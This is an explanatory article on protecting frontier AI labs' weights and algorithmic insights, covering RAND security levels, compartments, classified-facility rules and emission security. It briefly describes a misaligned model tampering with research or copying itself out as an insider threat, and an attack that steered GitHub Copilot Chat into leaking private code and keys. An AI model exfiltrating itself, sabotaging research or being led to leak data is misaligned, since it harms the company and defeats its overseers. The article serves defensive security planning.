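# Securing communications and internal networks for frontier AI development

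## What is protected, from whom, and on which networks

Communications and network security for frontier AI development consists of measures that keep an AI company's most valuable models and research from outsiders while letting its staff work with them. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable existing models when it is trained. Most of the measures are older than the AI industry. Governments running secret projects have long divided information among small groups, encrypted data sent between sites, kept sensitive computers off outside networks and monitored how people use them. AI companies have begun to adopt these practices because they expect some of the same attackers, though many of their researchers are used to open offices, shared code and published papers.

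A company cannot recall a model once a copy has leaked. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US policy research organization RAND, counts one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The count is based on press reports about a language model from Meta and another from the French company Mistral.

### Weights and algorithmic insights

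Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. A trillion of them, stored at two bytes each, make a two-terabyte file. RAND concentrated on weights because so much goes into producing them, including training data, computing time and research. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. A thief would have paid only to run it, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief would also need the model's architecture, which is how the numbers fit together, but the structure of the weights may reveal it.

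The file's size also helps the defender, because copying terabytes takes time and leaves traces in network traffic. Few people need to read the whole file, since most work with a model consists of sending it inputs and reading its outputs. A company can offer that through an interface that never exposes the weights. It can therefore keep the weights on a small set of guarded servers and keep copies from accumulating elsewhere.

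Algorithmic insights are techniques and know-how that improve models or make them cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to this second asset. Its examples include new architectures, ways of cleaning data, and methods for improving a finished model or making it cheaper to operate. The same insight may be in source code, a design document, a chat thread and the heads of thirty engineers at once. Some insights fit into a few lines of pseudocode, about a kilobyte of text, which is roughly two billion times smaller than the two-terabyte file of model weights. Participants in RAND's workshop remarked that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design on which most current language models are based, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The most valuable insights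 may be small, so a company cannot count on size to protect them.

A rival that steals such know-how can make up for a shortage of chips, because better algorithms reduce the computation a model needs. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, per year, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues round to three. Training runs meanwhile grew about fivefold a year, and the two effects multiply to about fifteenfold.

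A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they belong to one model that newer ones will overtake, whereas a stolen method can be used in every model the thief trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that turned raw text predictors into usable assistants. Anyone who obtained it before publication would have had no model to run, but would have had an advantage in each later generation. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to use a method, though one without them might sell it. Some insights lose their value within weeks because other laboratories find them independently.

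Someone who studies a model's weights carefully can recover some of the techniques used to make it, so protecting insights requires protecting the weights and adding further measures. A company may still decide to guard either the weights or the insights more heavily.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC), based on the resources available for a single operation. Each class has a matching security level (SL), the level of protection that should stop an operation of that class.

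| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical operations | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers taking easy chances | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer means but real access | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
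| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Standard operations by leading state agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | SL5 |

The top two classes, OC4 and OC5, can involve the same governments. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the handful they care about most. Which class a laboratory faces therefore depends a good deal on how badly a state wants what the laboratory has. Both classes also have advantages that a budget figure leaves out, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept traffic on communications infrastructure.

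The security levels are cumulative. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as current software, multifactor login and access logs. At SL2 the weights stay on servers and never on laptops, and the company encrypts them whenever they move. SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders, so fewer people can access the weights and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. At SL4 hardware replaces software in enforcing limits at critical points, including a limit on how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. At SL5 the weights, except for copies in production use, stay on a completely isolated network, under protection equal to what the US government gives its most restricted intelligence. SL3 has two independent layers of defense, SL4 has four, and SL5 has eight.

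RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. An SL4 system can "likely" stop most operations of the class it is meant to resist, whereas an SL5 system is only one that could plausibly be claimed to do so for its own class. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach for the time being and expected that companies would need help from the national security community to reach it. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts today's frontier companies at roughly SL3.

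All of this rests on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways to get at model weights, and asked how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Counts of known break-ins also understate what the best state attackers can do, because their operations seldom become public. The levels are useful as a common scale, but the upper end is much less certain than the numbering suggests.

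*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for reaching the top security level, adopts RAND's description of the OC5 attacker almost unchanged: about 1,000 experts, years of work, up to $1 billion, and access that a state has built up over decades. It adds a reason why an attacker would spend so much on an AI company. Its main case is a laboratory close to automating AI research, whose best model would be worth more used inside the company than sold to customers. A rival state would have strong motives to steal or sabotage such a model. The draft therefore covers sabotage and disruption as well as theft, while RAND covered only theft. It also treats AI models as possible insider threats, since a misaligned or compromised model might tamper with research or try to copy itself out.

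### How US classified work is ordered

The higher security levels use terms from the US government's classification system, which ranks information by the harm its disclosure could cause. Under Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, officials mark information Confidential if they can reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they can expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they can expect exceptionally grave damage.

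Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence, much of it about sources and methods, that agencies divide into named compartments, each with its own list of people allowed to see it. The label TS/SCI, which RAND uses as its benchmark for SL5, means Top Secret information of this kind. A person with a Top Secret clearance can't see anything in a compartment until its managers admit them.

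A clearance is the government's finding that someone is eligible for access up to a given level. Officials decide by weighing the results of a background investigation against the National Security Adjudicative Guidelines, which RAND's *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief* summarizes for applicants. They consider foreign ties, debts, drug use and past handling of protected information. The need-to-know rule also limits people, whatever their clearance, to information their work requires. The person holding the information must judge whether someone needs it before sharing it.

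Facilities and systems go through accreditation, a formal decision by a responsible authority that they may handle protected information. A facility for compartmented intelligence is called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) and may be one room or a whole building. Intelligence Community Directive 705 and its technical standards specify how to build one, including the walls, alarms and soundproofing. An official from outside the project checks the finished facility before any secret material goes in.

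The two-person rule requires two authorized people to take part in a sensitive action. The US military applies it to nuclear weapons and to its most sensitive cryptographic keys. It stops a traitor acting alone or one person's mistake, but is much less effective against two people who collude.

NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the common reference for computer systems. A control is a numbered requirement, for instance that a system run only software whose origin it has verified. An agency or industry picks a baseline rather than applying the entire catalogue, then writes an overlay, a document that adds, drops or tightens controls for its own circumstances. According to the unsigned prototype site *SL5 Control Catalog*, the Defense Department's Impact Level 6, for cloud services that handle Secret information,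 came about this way. Federal agencies must follow the catalogue, and contractors and private firms often do too, as Biometric Update's *NIST revision of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch update security* notes.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as an overlay on the same catalogue and took its building rules from Directive 705, with a few substitutions. "SL5-protected information" replaces classified information, the company's own vetting replaces the government clearance, and the company's chief security officer or site security manager replaces the accreditation authority. The last change makes approval less independent, because the person who approves the facility works for the company that wants to open it.

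### The networks of a frontier laboratory

Laboratories rarely publish maps of their networks, and each laboratory arranges its networks differently. The closest public outline is RAND's list of the settings in which a model needs protection: training, research on trained models, internal use, service to the public, and installation on a customer's own machines. This list, together with the systems any technology company has, suggests about six networks.

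The office and messaging network links laptops and phones to email, chat, video calls and shared documents. Staff use it from homes, hotels and coworking spaces, and it is always connected to the internet. The research network holds the code repositories, the records of experiments and a moderate number of accelerators (chips built for AI computation) for trying out ideas. The training cluster is far larger, with thousands of accelerators connected by fast internal links and working on a single model. An adjoining storage network holds the training data and the saved copies of the weights. Administrators use a separate management network to start, repair and reconfigure servers below the operating system. Its traffic is light, but it reaches nearly every machine. The public service network runs finished models for customers and has to accept requests from strangers.

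Several of these nominally separate networks may share hardware, a cloud provider or a login system, and an intruder who takes over a shared login system has a way into every network that uses it. The training site deserves particular attention because it holds weights, proprietary algorithms and training data together. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats such data centers as a separate class for this reason.

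Suppose a researcher has an idea for a cheaper way to train. She describes it in a chat message, writes some code on her laptop and sends the code to the repository on the research network. The code brings software packages from the public internet onto that network, since most AI code builds on open-source components. She tests the idea on a few dozen accelerators and shows colleagues a graph of the results. No valuable weights exist yet, but the chat system, the laptop, the repository and the experiment records already contain the idea, and several people know it.

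If the idea works, engineers include it in the next large training run, which moves code from the research network to the training cluster. Data that the company has scraped or bought moves from the internet into storage, then to the accelerators. During the run, the accelerators constantly exchange intermediate results, and at intervals the cluster writes a checkpoint, a complete copy of the weights, back to storage. It also sends a smaller volume of measurements to dashboards, which staff check from their laptops to follow progress. When a server fails, someone repairs it over the management network.

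The raw model then needs further training and testing, which is often when the weights first leave the cluster. Researchers load a checkpoint on other machines, adjust it, train it on tasks in simulated settings and test it for dangerous abilities, sometimes with outside testers. The company also uses the model internally as a coding assistant or research agent, so prompts and source code go to the model and its answers come back. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that information can leak here without being stolen, because an assistant with broad access to the code may show one team's restricted work to an employee who isn't authorized to see it.

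At release, the company copies the weights to the public service network, often to many servers in several data centers, some of which may belong to a cloud provider. This network receives customers' requests and returns replies, and records of that use may be sent back to the research network for use in developing the next model. If a customer runs the model on its own premises, the weights leave the developer's networks.

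By this time full copies may exist on the storage network, on research machines, on internal servers and across the public service. RAND makes it an early task, at SL2, to bring all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems, because most later controls depend on it. The public service is the hardest part to reconcile with SL5, the top level. RAND judged that nobody could yet use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The draft SL5 standard largely avoids this problem by putting development, training and internal use on a protected network with an air gap, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. A still more isolated weight enclave inside that network holds the most sensitive models. Customers cannot reach a model that exists only on this network, so the design suits a laboratory that keeps its best model for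 its own research much better than one that has to sell access to that model to pay for the data center.

### The SL5 Task Force and its draft standard

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025 within the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, lead the task force and wrote the standard with Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio and a colleague credited only as Guy. The group had around 40 people in May 2025, according to a conference talk, *Security* (2025), and has grown quickly since. The draft describes a technical track of 100 that includes security engineers from frontier laboratories, government specialists and data center operators.

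People who helped with the draft and agreed to be named include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. The draft therefore drew on people with direct experience of the problem. It has no legal force and does not commit any of the three organizations, and it cautions that being listed does not necessarily mean endorsing it.

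The Task Force wants laboratories to have the option of operating at SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and does not ask them to do so today. A company could then switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. (SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an undated project page, gives three to six months.) Version 0.1, of March 2026, therefore covers only measures with long lead times, in facilities, hardware and building a vetted workforce. A company can change a password policy in a week, but a shielded building takes years to plan and construct, and chip makers settle the security features of an accelerator long before they sell it.

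A laboratory that met every requirement in the draft would still fall short of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues say that it would also need most controls from existing high-security baselines, and they leave the detailed mapping from Impact Level 6 to later revisions. They also defer specific defenses against misaligned AI models, although they expect that much of what stops a foreign intelligence service would hinder a model too.

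The web edition of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has 43 controls in ten families and is still numbered 0.1. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) dates its latest update to June 4, 2026. Thiergart's team is also prototyping mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier laboratories, according to a profile of her by MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers.

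## Dividing information into compartments

Each compartment has its own list of people allowed access, which limits how much one traitor, stolen password or careless conversation can give away. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalization as the central principle for protecting algorithmic insights, which a company can't simply keep on a few guarded servers.

### How a US compartment works

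To see classified information in the United States, a person must have a clearance, a need to know, and a signed nondisclosure agreement, according to a Defense Department checklist reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2025). Outside a compartment, whoever holds a document judges who needs to see it. A compartment replaces that judgment with a list of people an official has approved in advance.

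The US has two main systems of compartments. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) covers intelligence, and special access programs cover other secrets, often weapons and military technology, that need more protection than their classification level normally gives. Both follow much the same steps.

The first step in creating a compartment is to name it. The Department of Defense's *Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) Administrative Security Manual* (2012), last amended in 2020, covers Special Intelligence (mostly intercepted communications), TALENT KEYHOLE (collection from satellites and aircraft), GAMMA, and a control system for human sources. A good codeword doesn't reveal its subject to outsiders, so staff can safely put it on a form or a computer account.

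To add someone to a compartment's access list, a manager nominates them and the organization's senior intelligence official decides whether they need to know. The official may not delegate this authority further. The manual allows nominations only for people with a confirmed operational need, and says they should have more than a year left in the job after admission. This keeps the list short and avoids investigating people who would barely use their access. Special access programs have their own nomination packages and reviews, and a program can also fix the number of positions, or billets, that carry access. Admitting another person then requires a free billet or a justification for a new one.

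The new member signs a further nondisclosure agreement specific to compartmented information and attends an indoctrination briefing, called a "read-in". A security officer explains what the compartment protects, how to handle it and with whom the member may discuss it. The member's obligations continue after they leave, and include submitting writing on related subjects for review before publication.

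Documents carry the compartment's name as well as their classification. A page headed TOP SECRET//SI/TK//NOFORN contains Top Secret information from both Special Intelligence and TALENT KEYHOLE, and NOFORN bars its release to foreign nationals. A reader needs a Top Secret clearance and must be on the access lists for both compartments. Authors also mark individual paragraphs so that colleagues know which ones are unrestricted and can be reused. For special access programs, the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) also requires an annual inventory and sets rules for copying, transporting and destroying material.

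When a member changes jobs, the security officer takes them off the list, closes their access and debriefs them, and the member acknowledges their remaining obligations. They may keep their clearance and join another compartment the next day. They still remember what they learned, so the government then relies on the agreement and the threat of prosecution to keep them from disclosing it.

Someone who sees compartmented material by mistake gets a short briefing and signs an inadvertent disclosure agreement, while security staff find out what happened and assess the damage. An accurate access list also helps here, because investigators can use it to check who was supposed to have the information.

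### Groves, Los Alamos and Klaus Fuchs

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, used compartments on a large scale. General Leslie Groves, who ran it from 1942, wrote in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) that his rule was for each person to know everything needed for the job and nothing else. He thought this helped the work as well as security, because people who knew only their own task would concentrate on it. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, tens of thousands of people built and ran uranium plants, and most did not know what the product was for.

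The rule could be dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that staff at Oak Ridge were storing uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because nobody had told them enough physics to recognize the hazard. The bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, had to send him there to explain it.

Los Alamos itself had few internal barriers between scientists. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, argued that physicists couldn't design a bomb if each group saw only its own part of the problem, and Groves reluctantly agreed to a more open arrangement. Scientists with the right badge could talk to colleagues in other divisions and attend a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's main difficulties. In return, they accepted a fence around the site, censored mail and limits on travel. Groves still restricted what they could share with the project's other sites.

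Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, was an insider who passed secrets to the Soviet Union. He began in 1941, while working on the British bomb project. In late 1943 he came to New York with a British team to work on gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium, and in August 1944 he moved to the theoretical division at Los Alamos. The Americans had relied on the British to vet him. In 1945 he gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He did not confess until 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested a close copy of that bomb.

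Even the strictest compartments would have given Fuchs access to the central secret, because he was working on implosion, the method of setting off the plutonium bomb. They might have limited what else he learned from the colloquium and from colleagues' work. The case of David Greenglass, another Soviet source at Los Alamos, gives some idea of the benefit. Greenglass was a machinist who made parts for the implosion experiments, and he could supply only rough sketches and descriptions.

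Fuchs also carried knowledge from one part of the project to another by changing jobs. A list shows who has access today, but someone who has worked in three compartments still knows what was in the first two.

### One question at five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rank these choices for AI companies as part of their five Insight Security Levels (ISL1 to ISL5). They give the example of a fictional company whose training team has a secret recipe, a set of techniques and settings that produces a model of a given ability with much less computation than competitors need. They put the saving at hundreds of millions of dollars. Dr. Chen, who works on a separate team that chooses training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data, but she doesn't need the recipe itself.

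In a company with no compartments, she asks a colleague in a chat channel. The colleague pastes in the complete recipe and the analysis behind it, and she downloads them to her laptop. Dozens of employees can read the channel. An intruder who takes over her laptop or any of those employees' accounts gets both, and the company cannot later work out how many copies exist.

ISL1 provides sound general security, including multifactor login and a managed chat system that keeps records. But it has no compartments, so Dr. Chen can open the training team's repository and read the recipe herself. An intruder who steals any one login in the company can do the same, then move on to every other team's work.

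At ISL2, staff routinely share information on a need-to-know basis. Only the training team and people with an explicit need can open the team's repository. When Dr. Chen needs information from the training team, she asks her manager, who asks the team's lead, and the lead sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. An intruder who gets into her account can read the summary and her own team's files. However, the arrangement depends on managers. A lead in a hurry might send the whole document, and at this level the company has no formal system for authorizing the exchange.

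At ISL3, the company formalizes the compartments. It records which ones exist and which systems belong to each, keeps an access list for each, and gives each a codeword. In the example, the training team's compartment is ALPINE and the data team's is SUMMIT. Members sign agreements that name the codeword, and the company also treats the list matching codewords to subjects as sensitive. The login system enforces the access lists, so removing a person's name ends their access to that compartment on every connected system. Files carry labels that stop users from copying them to unapproved folders or cloud services.

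Dr. Chen now sees no ALPINE documents. ALPINE's owner authorizes a transfer, a member writes a sanitized summary, and the summary goes through a channel that logs it. Because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before, the system also raises an alert. An intruder who controls all of SUMMIT's systems gets the summary but would have to request anything more. The company can notice a pattern of requests to one compartment after another.

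ISL4 gives each compartment its own encryption keys and, where feasible, its own system for managing them, so an intruder with full administrator rights on every SUMMIT server still can't read ALPINE's files. Two authorized ALPINE members must approve Dr. Chen's request. A guarded transfer system then decrypts the summary, re-encrypts it with SUMMIT's keys and adds a mark unique to her copy. If that copy turns up at a competitor, the mark identifies the transfer, the recipient and the date. The operating system also tracks what she does with the summary. If she copies a passage into a new document, that document inherits the original's restrictions.

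A mark in a file can't help trace a leak if someone only retells the file's contents. ISL4 therefore includes canary traps, in which the company gives different groups slightly different versions of a recipe. An altered setting can survive retelling and show which group it came from. However, someone has to make sure that nobody trains an expensive model using the altered version.

At ISL5 the teams work in separate, isolated buildings, and the most sensitive compartments also use different suppliers, so that one tampered product is less likely to reach several of them. Nobody can belong to two of these compartments at once, and a person who changes compartments may have to wait through a cooling-off period. Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her question goes through administrators who are allowed to know that a request exists but not to see its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers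 write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it across on removable media. An intruder who takes over all of SUMMIT learns nothing about ALPINE beyond such summaries, and to learn more has to start a new operation against different people in a different building.

ISL5 comes closest to preventing a case like that of Fuchs. It would have kept him from working on diffusion and bomb design at the same time and delayed his move between them, but he would still have remembered his earlier work. A recruited member of ALPINE would still know the recipe. From ISL2 upward, protection depends on the summary, because a person has to decide how much detail answers the question without revealing the method. Ten careful summaries for ten different teams might together reveal a lot, so the reviewer needs to know what earlier ones contained.

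Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest separating model architecture from data processing, for example, or general methods from those that give a model a dangerous ability, but they do not prescribe where to draw the boundaries. A large training run crosses such boundaries because it needs the architecture, data methods and training settings together. As a partial solution at ISL3, they propose that the build system assemble the sensitive parts only when a job starts, then delete or lock the assembled version afterwards. Few people then need a lasting copy of the whole, but the machines running the job still hold it during the run.

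### Why the length of the list matters

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a shorter list helps. Suppose each account with access to a secret has a 0.5% chance per year of falling to an intruder, and that what happens to one account has no bearing on the others. The chance that all *n* accounts stay safe for a year is 0.995 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of exposure is

1 − 0.995ⁿ.

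That comes to 99.3% with 1,000 accounts and 18% with 40. Over three years, the figure for 40 accounts rises to 45%. Even a short list is therefore better suited to a secret that will lose its value in a year or two than to one that has to last a decade.

Accounts in a real company are not independent, because they share a login system, administrators and software, and one flaw can expose them all. If an intruder also has a 2% yearly chance of taking over the shared login system, the 40-account secret has a 19.8% chance of exposure. Cutting the list to ten accounts lowers this to 6.8%, but no cut can bring it below 2%. The same break-in would expose every other compartment that relies on that login system. Past a certain point, a company gains more from separate keys and login systems than from removing another account.

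The average rate is also misleading because attackers choose their targets. A rate of 0.5% might be right for an ordinary employee, but a state that knows which 40 people have the recipe will concentrate on them. If that raises the risk to 5% per account, the chance of exposure within a year is 87%, nearly five times the earlier figure. This is a good reason to keep the list secret, as ISL5 does with the membership of ALPINE.

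### What the experts agreed on, and the cost to research

RAND published the ladder on July 20, 2026, but most of the evidence dates from May 2025. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco and ten who worked separately, and interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Participants answered yes or no to whether each class of attacker could use a given method and whether defenses could counter it. The team converted the answers to a five-point scale and compared attackers' capability with the strength of the defense to find levels that were too weak or too strict. The team also asked people attending the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to comment on a draft.

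The study covers 44 methods of attack, 38 of them from RAND's earlier work on model weights. Five of the six new ones involve people talking, such as former employees, or someone watching or listening, such as through hidden microphones. The sixth is poisoned training data that makes a model leak secrets later.

These are the opinions of a group in which, according to RAND's table of expertise, four participants worked in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence attacks. One is listed under AI research and one under AI safety. The group is well placed to judge how a spy would go after a recipe, but much less so to judge how far ISL4 would slow down the people who write recipes.

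The experts agreed that protecting insights requires fairly sophisticated compartments and that insiders and human spying are among the main dangers. They also largely agreed on what belongs in ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded buildings. Several experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential for defending against states.

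The sharpest dispute was over lost productivity. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, people disagreed about whether the benefit of strong security justified that loss for a particular company, but neither side generally denied the loss or the need for security.

One reason to expect compartments to hinder research substantially is that AI researchers often combine ideas from different areas. RAND concedes that ISL5's ban on belonging to two top compartments is especially hard on them. Dr. Chen gets an answer to the question she asked, but because she never sees the recipe, she can't notice that it fails for a reason only a data specialist would recognize. Oppenheimer made much the same argument for open discussion at Los Alamos, and the storage problem at Oak Ridge shows what can go wrong without it.

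As a rough estimate, if compartments slowed one company's progress by a tenth, its yearly gain from better algorithms would fall from the field's 2.8-fold to 2.5-fold. That is a loss of about 10% in effective computing power, and the gap would grow each year. This estimate assumes both the 10% slowdown and that the company would otherwise progress at the field's rate. The loss would be hard to justify to protect a method that three other laboratories will find next month, but it looks small for one that would save a rival state years of work.

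RAND's framework lets a company choose a security level for each insight, so it doesn't have to pick one level for the whole firm. It could hold a handful of recipes at ISL4 and leave most research at ISL2. The researchers who work on those recipes would bear most of the burden, and their time may be the most valuable.

### Tents, and assistants that see everything

Some AI companies have begun to restrict access internally. In July 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had limited how many staff could see sensitive algorithms and unreleased products, a practice OpenAI called "information tenting". During work on o1, a model released in 2024, employees had to check that a colleague was in the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared office space. The newspaper linked OpenAI's wider tightening of security to the release of a competing model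 by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, but OpenAI was already using tents before then.

A tent is a kind of compartment. It resembles ISL3 if software enforces the list of members and logs what leaves the tent, but is closer to ISL2 if it relies on colleagues asking each other who is on the list. The *Financial Times* also reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was reviewing papers more strictly before publication and holding some back for months. RAND places publication review at ISL4, so companies may well adopt measures from different levels at once. Both accounts come from press reports rather than audits.

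Companies are also giving their staff AI assistants, which are more useful the more they can read. An assistant that can read all the code is in effect on every access list, and it may answer Dr. Chen's question by quoting the recipe.

How well a company can prevent this depends on how the assistant got the information. Many assistants look up documents when someone asks a question. The search system can check that person's permissions first and leave out anything they aren't allowed to see. Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026), a commentary on government systems, warns of security incidents when one assistant indexes documents at several classification levels and the search doesn't enforce those levels.

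Permission checks work much less well for information the model learned in training, because it is spread through the weights and not stored in a separate file that an access list could protect. Anyone who can use the model may be able to extract it with the right question. Fortune (2026) quotes an interviewee, Harding, who calls this a Catch-22 because a model trained on enough information to do its job "knows too much". According to Fortune, the problem is worse for an intelligence agency than for a company because a breach there could endanger lives. At ISL2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose that a company review any use of sensitive insights as training data and keep the resulting model inside the same security boundary. If that boundary surrounds the entire company, the model can still carry information from one team to another.

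Even correct permissions can fail if an outsider can influence the assistant. In 2025, researchers showed that attackers could obtain source code and cloud access keys from private repositories through GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used coding assistant. The assistant had legitimate access to the data it exposed. ISL4 bans assistants that send code to an outside vendor, which removes one route for such attacks, but the ban does not cover assistants that a company runs itself.

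The stricter option is to apply ISL5's rule for staff to software too, giving each top compartment its own assistant, trained and run only on that compartment's material. This would take more accelerators and more people to maintain them, and ALPINE's assistant could not learn from SUMMIT's work. A company that hopes to automate much of its research would lose a lot from that separation, because the systems doing the research would be under the same access restrictions as Dr. Chen.

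## Protecting conversations, messages and stray signals

An access list controls who receives a secret, but those people still have to discuss it. Someone nearby may overhear them, read their screens or intercept their messages. Many algorithmic insights are small enough to steal this way, although model weights are too large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues collect historical examples. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which US intelligence did not find until 1952. In 2004 Australian agents posing as aid workers bugged East Timor's cabinet room during negotiations over oil revenue.

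### Rooms for secret conversations

US intelligence agencies discuss compartmented information in SCIFs. The Intelligence Community's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) treats a SCIF's walls, floor, ceiling, doors and windows as one perimeter that must resist both forced and secret entry. Builders must join these surfaces permanently and finish them so that a new hole would be visible, including above false ceilings and below raised floors.

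The construction details are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). Its suggested standard wall has three layers of gypsum board on metal or wooden studs, with sound-absorbing material between the studs. Two of the layers go on the inside, with staggered joints so that no gap runs straight through both. Builders seal the wall where it meets the floor and ceiling slabs, then paint it over its full height. An air duct with an opening larger than 96 square inches needs steel bars or a grille, unless the opening is less than six inches across in one direction.

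The perimeter of a room where people discuss secrets must have a Sound Transmission Class of at least 45, which means it reduces speech by roughly 45 decibels, to about one part in 30,000 of its original power. Someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. Rooms with amplified sound, such as video conference rooms, need a rating of 50, which leaves about one part in 100,000. If a wall falls short, staff can play noise through loudspeakers near doors, ducts and windows, loud enough that a listener outside can't follow a conversation.

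These rules guard against accidental overhearing. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says they are not meant to stop deliberate interception with technical equipment, which may need very little sound. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of a chip bag and other everyday objects vibrating slightly from sound. To protect against a capable listener, a SCIF therefore also needs inspections for hidden devices, and its contents must be kept out of sight.

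Under the specifications, designers should avoid windows where possible. Any windows must not open, must block sight and sound, and need alarms if they are within 18 feet of the ground or a climbable platform. The draft SL5 standard for AI companies, by Thiergart and colleagues, is stricter. It prohibits windows in protected areas unless a safety code requires one, and any such window must be shielded against radio waves and optical surveillance.

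A phone brings a microphone, a camera and a radio transmitter into the room. US rules for SCIFs, the secure facilities where people handle classified intelligence, rank portable devices by risk, from calculators (low) to smartphones (high). Inside the United States, an official can admit a high-risk device only if a government agency or contractor owns it, the work requires it, and security staff have reduced its risk to low. Anyone who leaves a device unattended abroad may not bring it back into a SCIF. The draft SL5 standard bans wireless devices from protected areas altogether.

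Some desk telephones transmit sound from the room down the line even when the handset is on the hook. Security staff must assume that a telephone model does this until specialists have tested it. They also limit speakerphones, disconnect video cameras when nobody is using them, and label every cable that enters the SCIF.

### Alarms when nobody is there

The time guards have to respond to an alarm depends on how staff store secret material. With closed storage, staff lock it in government-approved safes, and guards have 15 minutes to arrive. With open storage, it can stay on desks and computers, so guards have five minutes, or 15 if outer layers of security, such as a fence and controlled entry to the building, are likely to reveal an intruder earlier. In a walking test, the motion sensors must detect someone who takes four steps, at one step per second, in at least three of every four trials.

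An AI data center is closer to open storage, because a running training cluster can't be locked in a safe overnight. The draft SL5 standard gives guards five minutes to respond for open storage and omits the longer alternative. A company would probably need guards on site at all hours to meet that limit.

Soundproofing matters much less in a server hall, and the Intelligence Community requires it only for SCIFs where people discuss secrets. Thiergart and colleagues also say that the applicable building rules depend on whether a company is protecting only weights and encryption keys or also guarding against algorithm theft and sabotage. A company that wants to protect algorithms has to soundproof the places where researchers talk. The draft allows offices in cities such as San Francisco to be on the protected network, but they must follow the same facility rules as the data center.

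### TEMPEST, red and black

Electronic equipment gives off radio waves while it works, and traces of its activity can also travel along power lines, metal pipes and nearby cables. TEMPEST is the US government's name for studying these leaks and protecting against them. According to a declassified National Security Agency history, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories noticed during the Second World War that an encryption machine caused spikes on an instrument elsewhere in the laboratory. Engineers later recorded such signals from a building about 80 feet away and recovered roughly three quarters of the secret text, because the machine gave off traces of the unencrypted message while processing it.

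A leak of this kind may carry very little data. At a hypothetical 10 bits per second, an attacker would need about 26 seconds to collect a 256-bit encryption key, 13 minutes for a kilobyte of pseudocode, and around 50,000 years for the two-terabyte file of model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also consider this route impractical for weights but more feasible for insights, and especially for the keys and login details that protect them. A stolen key could still endanger the weights if the attacker found another way to copy the encrypted file.

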